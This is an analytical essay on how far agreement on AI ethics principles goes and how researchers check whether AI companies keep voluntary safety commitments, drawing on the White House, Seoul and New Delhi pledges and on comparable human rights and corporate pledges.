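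Toulmin's account comes from one observer, who was arguing against relying on principles. The commission also agreed on general principles. *Public Moral Discourse* notes that it defended its recommendations with arguments and developed its moral principles in the *Belmont Report*. The two accounts are compatible if the commissioners agreed on respect for persons, beneficence and justice but had different religious or philosophical grounds for them. Their disagreement would then be about the grounds for principles like those in AI lists, not the principles themselves, so we shouldn't conclude that people can agree on cases without sharing any principles.

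### Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements

The commissioners' experience raises the question of whether an agreement is worth having if people hold it for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks it often is. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argues that people in legal disputes try to agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without trying to settle fundamental principles. If they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more specific. He sees this as an important source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show each other respect.

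But the agreement may not last once circumstances change. Suppose a hospital's medical director chooses the opaque stroke system because it saves lives, and its finance director chooses it because it saves money. They have no reason to argue until a supplier offers a cheaper system that misses more strokes. New versions of AI systems are released often, so such agreements may need frequent renewal.

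Most AI lists are agreements on abstractions. Sunstein's 1995 account doesn't fit such agreements, but his *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) does. It describes how people who disagree about a great deal can write a constitution by agreeing on phrases such as "freedom of speech". AI lists use similar wording, but a constitution usually has courts whose interpretations bind even people who prefer another reading. An AI list seldom has anyone with that authority, so each endorser can keep its own interpretation indefinitely.

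### Rawls's overlapping consensus

The philosopher John Rawls argued that people with different religions and moral outlooks could live under the same institutions through an overlapping consensus, in which each group endorses the same basic principles of justice for its own moral reasons. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, illustrate this with religious toleration. A Christian might support toleration out of a belief that each person answers to God for their own beliefs, while a follower of John Stuart Mill might support it because they value free discussion.

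Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side accepts because it suits its interests for now. A truce is likely to collapse when one side becomes stronger, whereas people who support a principle on moral grounds still have a reason to keep to it.

A list endorsed by a church, a trade union and a technology company is an overlapping consensus only if all three have moral reasons for endorsing it, and their signatures don't show whether they do. If the company signed because it feared regulation, its support is closer to a truce. Rawls was also concerned with the basic structure of a society, so even a sincere agreement on AI principles for one industry would be much narrower than what he had in mind.

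Dryzek and Niemeyer doubt that the idea can handle deep differences. They point out that the groups in the toleration example are all liberals of some sort. They also cite the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks that people who support toleration for different reasons support different kinds of toleration, and would recommend different actions just when a dispute needed settling. "Transparency" has the same problem. A company that gives explanations to earn customers' trust can stop once they trust it, but a campaigner who believes that people have a right to an explanation would object.

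### Dryzek and Niemeyer's meta-consensus

Dryzek and Niemeyer propose a less demanding goal. People can go on disagreeing about what to do as long as they agree on which values, beliefs and options deserve consideration, which the authors call meta-consensus. Applied to the stroke system, it would look like this:

| | Ordinary consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Everyone puts accuracy first | Everyone accepts that accuracy and explanation are both legitimate concerns |
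| Beliefs | Everyone expects the opaque system to catch more strokes in practice | Everyone accepts that both this expectation and doubts about it are credible |
| Preferences | Everyone wants the opaque system | Everyone agrees on which systems are acceptable and what the choice between them is about |

Asking voters for full rankings can make a vote easier to interpret. In the juries' criminal justice vote, System A got 15 votes, B got 13 and C got 8. Suppose the jurors all saw the choice as a line from most explanation to most accuracy, with B in the middle. C's voters would then prefer B to A, and A's voters would prefer B to C, so B would beat A by 21 votes to 15 and C by 28 to 8. The jurors voted only for their favourite, so we can't tell whether they saw the choice this way, but full rankings could help show whether they did.

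Of the three theories, meta-consensus probably describes AI lists best. A bank reading a list that includes both privacy and fairness can learn that it should be ready to answer for both, but not which to put first. That may be very little to agree on. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite psychological research in which people mostly accept the same basic values but rank them differently. If so, organisers could have predicted most of the agreement on a list before anyone voted.

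Lists also tend to omit the other two kinds of meta-consensus. The EU's experts could not agree on whether to rule out some uses of AI, so they disagreed about which options were acceptable. Many also considered their colleagues' worries about long-term risks unrealistic, so they didn't fully accept each other's beliefs as credible. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that any meta-consensus excludes something, and that people should examine what it excludes and how the group reached it.

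They give an example of how much work real agreement can take. In Colorado, 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians, met monthly and then weekly to advise the state on HIV policy. Neither side changed its values, but the group eventually agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with a range of moral views. The activists accepted moral education in schools, and the Christians accepted sexually explicit material aimed at gay men, though each side still found the measure it accepted objectionable. An AI group could record this kind of agreement by asking each member to name a measure they dislike but would accept.

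## Checking what endorsers do afterwards

People who agree on a principle, and even on how it applies to a particular case, may still not act on it. To find out whether endorsers keep a promise, researchers have to decide what would count as keeping it and then look for evidence. Most AI principles are too general for this, so they have concentrated on the more specific commitments companies have made since 2023.

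The most detailed check so far covers the eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 indicators and scored each company 1 or 0 on each. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on securing their model weights, averaging 17 per cent.

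### Scoring one indicator

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies therefore promised, among other things, to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to notice employees who might steal or leak the weights. Wang and colleagues scored this promise as follows:

1. They took the phrase from the commitment and made it an indicator.
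2. They wrote a criterion, which was that the company runs such a programme for its models or AI services.
3. They collected what each company had published by the end of 2024, partly with the help of an AI search tool. They ignored leaks and press reports.
4. Two of them separately gave each company 1 or 0, with a quotation to justify each score.
5. The whole team discussed any disagreement and settled on a final score.

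Anthropic got 1 because its safety policy indicates that it has an insider risk programme. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to other firms, but it got 0 because the researchers found no evidence that it protects its own AI this way. OpenAI also got 0 for lack of evidence. Palantir got 1 by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it doesn't develop frontier models.

The criterion is easier to meet than the promise. The companies promised a programme that would match the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets, but the point Anthropic received shows only that one of its policies mentions a programme.

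The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76 per cent), roughly halfway between the agreement expected by chance and perfect agreement. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

Other choices affected the totals:

- Eight companies make no audio or image models, but got all four points for watermarking anyway. This added 13 percentage points to each of their scores.
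- The average for securing weights is 17 per cent if Palantir gets no points and 23 per cent if it gets full marks by default. Wang and colleagues give both figures.
- The overall average falls from 53 to 49 per cent if each commitment, rather than each indicator, counts equally.
- The companies promised to offer rewards for finding flaws in their AI systems *or* to include those systems in an existing reward scheme. Wang and colleagues made these two indicators, so a company that did one of them scored 50 per cent. The average was 34 per cent, but half of the companies did at least one and so arguably kept the promise.

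These problems don't make the study unreliable. Wang and colleagues published every score with its justification, so readers can find the problems and recalculate. But a headline such as "AI companies keep half their promises" would be more precise than the figures justify.

### Why a zero is weak evidence of inaction

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company could have an excellent insider threat programme and not disclose it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves.

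Suppose that 60 per cent of companies have such a programme, but only one in ten of those mentions it in public. A company that scores 0 then still has a 57 per cent chance of having one, so the score barely changes our estimate. A zero for reporting a model's limitations is much more informative, because the company promised to publish them. Seven of the 30 indicators, including this one, cover things that companies promised to publish.

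A score of 1 can mislead too. Meta scored 1 for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, but Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Asking the companies directly helps a little. MIT Technology Review did this in 2024 and got answers from six of the first seven signers. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of watermarking and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), but less evidence of information sharing. An inspector with access to internal records could learn far more, but the White House commitments didn't provide for one.

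### Early signers and later ones

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. Six of the seven early signers also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and no other company in the study did, so the gap may not mean that eager signers are more committed.

| Companies | Average score |
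|---|---|
| Six early signers in the Frontier Model Forum | 74% |
| Inflection, the other early signer | 37% |
| Eight later signers | 45% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13% |

Inflection signed early but scored below the later group's average. This suggests that the date of signing isn't what matters, though one company is weak evidence, especially as Microsoft hired much of Inflection's staff in 2024.

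Wang and colleagues think the early signers' business practices probably fitted the commitments better, which seems right. The July text named several of those companies' models, while Palantir and Salesforce signed promises about frontier models that had little to do with their main business. The early group also had two more months to publish documents, but this probably explains little of the gap because both groups had more than 15 months.

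### The Seoul and New Delhi commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the deadline for publishing the frameworks as the Paris summit of February 2025.

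A promise to publish a framework is among the easiest AI promises to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies as of late 2025, including 10 of the original 16. It leaves out IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on devices. A more generous checker could count both and report 14. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signers had published a framework.

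Stricter checks gave worse results. The Midas Project, a campaign group, concluded in February 2025 that most of the original 16 had not kept every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, then scored the contents of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. A company could score 54 per cent by copying the best practices already found across the 12 frameworks.

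No company undertook at Seoul to manage risk like a nuclear power station, so a score of 18 per cent doesn't mean a promise was broken. But all 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, which is close to something they did promise. Their thresholds often rely on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Stelling and colleagues also found that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development, which lets them keep their word without pausing.

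At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, governments endorsed a declaration, and companies separately made two commitments. According to Fortune (2026), the companies would publish anonymised findings on how people use their AI systems and strengthen testing in a wider range of languages. TIME observed that the commitments did not openly mention the earlier summits' work on AI risks.

Nobody appears to have scored companies on the New Delhi commitments yet. The first should be fairly easy to check, since a company either publishes usage data or doesn't. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already published research of this kind in 2025, so they could comply without doing anything new. The second, on strengthening testing, can only be checked against a baseline. Going from ten test languages last year to eleven this year would count as strengthening, but outsiders couldn't confirm even that small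 increase unless the company published both numbers.

### Promises that companies rewrote

A checker can also miss a promise that a company has withdrawn. Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a US military project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed seven objectives and, in a separate section, four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms.

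In February 2025 Google replaced its AI principles with a shorter text under three headings and dropped the section on applications it would not pursue. The executives who announced the change cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The new text keeps much of the general language, including references to international law and human rights, but omits the part that outsiders could most easily have used against Google.

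Google had little reason to delete the exclusions in its 2018 list if they would never have limited what it did, so they probably did constrain the company, or would soon have done so. A sceptic could reply that a promise means little if a company can delete it when it becomes inconvenient.

Companies have also revised their safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, and some of the pledges now depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the index's seven reviewers share the institute's concerns about AI risk. The grades involve a good deal of judgement, but the old and new frameworks are public,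 so anyone can check the revisions.

If two companies each pledge to pause unless the other carries on, both can carry on without breaking their pledges. A company has a reasonable case for this condition, since pausing alone might hand the lead to a less careful rival. But with the condition, the pledges give outsiders no protection against the race they are worried about.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to revise a framework, since they learn more about the risks and a framework from 2023 may contain tests that no longer make sense. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening unless companies publish a list of changes with reasons. The number of revisions also makes checking harder. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them since February 2026, so anyone comparing the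 company's conduct with its promises first has to establish which version applied at the time.

### Predicting conduct and changing it

If everyone who signs a pledge keeps it, signing may have changed their behaviour, or they may have signed because they already behaved that way. The difference may not matter to a customer choosing between suppliers, as long as signers are more reliable, but it should matter a great deal to an organiser who wants to improve an industry.

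The two can come apart completely. The table shows the share of companies that test their models before release, for two invented pledges.

| | Signers before | Signers after | Non-signers throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge A | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Pledge B | 20% | 40% | 50% |

Companies that signed pledge A are more likely to test than those that didn't, but the pledge itself had no effect on testing. Pledge B doubled the share of its signers that test, assuming that share would otherwise have stayed at 20 per cent, but they are still less likely to test than companies that didn't sign.

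Wang and colleagues' study can't settle either question for the White House commitments, because every company in it had signed and the researchers didn't measure what the companies were doing beforehand. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies, only two of which, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not signed at Seoul. The four highest-ranked companies had all signed, but so had xAI and Mistral, two of the three that failed. DeepSeek was the third, and Alibaba ranked above all three. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights. On this evidence, a Seoul signature does little to distinguish the better companies from the worse ones.

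Google's principles show how hard it is to identify a cause. A few days before publishing them, Google told employees that it would not renew its Project Maven contract. Employees' protest against the contract probably explains both decisions, but a researcher who didn't know about the protest might conclude that the principles ended the contract.

### Human rights treaties

Governments' promises have a much longer record. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared the practices of 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified a treaty often had worse records than Hathaway would otherwise have expected. She suggested that ratifying can relieve the pressure on a government to improve, because the government gets credit for the promise and nobody checks its conduct closely.

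Later researchers questioned the measurements. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argued that monitors had become stricter, looking in more places and counting more acts as abuse, so a government could improve and still get the same score. When he adjusted for this, ratifying the UN's convention against torture was associated with better conduct. Comparisons of AI companies over time have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues describe an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index with 33 indicators, while Axios counts 37 in the 2026 edition, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean a company got worse.

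A dispute about the International Monetary Fund deals more directly with whether a promise changes behaviour. Members can accept a legal duty not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade, and those that accept it mostly comply. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that the duty had little effect because the governments that accepted it were mostly those already likely to keep their payments open. Simmons and Hopkins replied the same year that some effect remained when they compared similar countries. Researchers had decades of data on whole countries and still couldn't easily agree on how much the promise had changed.

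In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons found that treaties brought the clearest improvements in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. Citizens there had something to gain from a treaty and enough freedom to use it in court, in parliament or in street protests. Citizens of stable democracies mostly had the rights already, and those of stable dictatorships weren't able to use the treaty.

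### Two corporate pledges

Companies that join the United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, support what are now ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. These are about as general as most AI lists. Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed almost 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse than non-members on the more expensive and fundamental aspects of social and environmental performance, and improved only on superficial ones. The Compact requires members to report on their progress and has expelled thousands of companies for not reporting, but a company that files its reports can stay in whatever its conduct.

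In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a statement in which 181 of them committed to serving customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies whether their boards had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said their boards had not. Boards normally expect to approve a major change in a company's purpose, so most of the chief executives probably didn't think they were making one.

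Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that the signers had broken environmental and labour rules more often than other firms in their industries. The companies could answer that they already served all these groups and had nothing to change, but then we would expect them to have behaved better than others. The finding is evidence about what signing predicts. It doesn't show that signing made any company behave worse, since companies with a poor record may simply have had more need of a good statement.

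### Testing a code of ethics by experiment

Researchers can avoid the problem of who chooses to sign by randomly choosing who sees a set of principles. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill did this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. They told about half that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it followed the ACM code and showed them a short version of it.

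Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, such as how much user data to collect. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. In one situation, based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the developer could write software that cheats on a test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to do it, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

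The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. With groups of about 50, a difference has to be roughly 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general reminder. Participants read a code that someone else had chosen, which may have less influence than one they had publicly endorsed.

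McNamara and colleagues had adapted an earlier study of business students that also found no effect. They cite six other studies, outside software, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code of ethics was present. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with software developers since. On this evidence, showing developers a code of ethics seems unlikely to change their decisions dramatically.

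More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. Students were not randomly assigned to learn about the scandal, so those who knew of it may have been more careful anyway. Still, an organisation that wants its principles to influence engineers could reasonably try teaching with real cases.

### When soft promises have mattered

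These cases suggest that a voluntary promise is more likely to change behavior when someone monitors it, when people close to the endorser can use it to apply pressure, or when it becomes law. AI commitments meet these conditions unevenly.

The White House commitments included no monitoring. Outsiders have done some, and have covered the Seoul commitments better because those required companies to publish something. Most of this work relies on public documents. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies pay an outside reviewer to check whether they follow their own frameworks, and reports that Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, have committed to this. Such a reviewer could examine the company's internal practices, though one chosen and paid by the company may hesitate to criticize it harshly.

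A company's employees may be the nearest equivalent to Simmons's citizens. Google's staff helped end a military contract in 2018, but they did not prevent the company from dropping its exclusions in 2025. The New Delhi commitments have no monitor and no obvious group that would protest if a company ignored them.

The Seoul commitments are the furthest along in becoming law. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with parts of the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. A company may therefore have to write a framework even if it signed nothing at Seoul.

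California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. That is a small sum for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A company can also reduce its risk of a fine by promising less, which gives it a reason to prefer a vague framework. Legislators can limit this by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU's code does.
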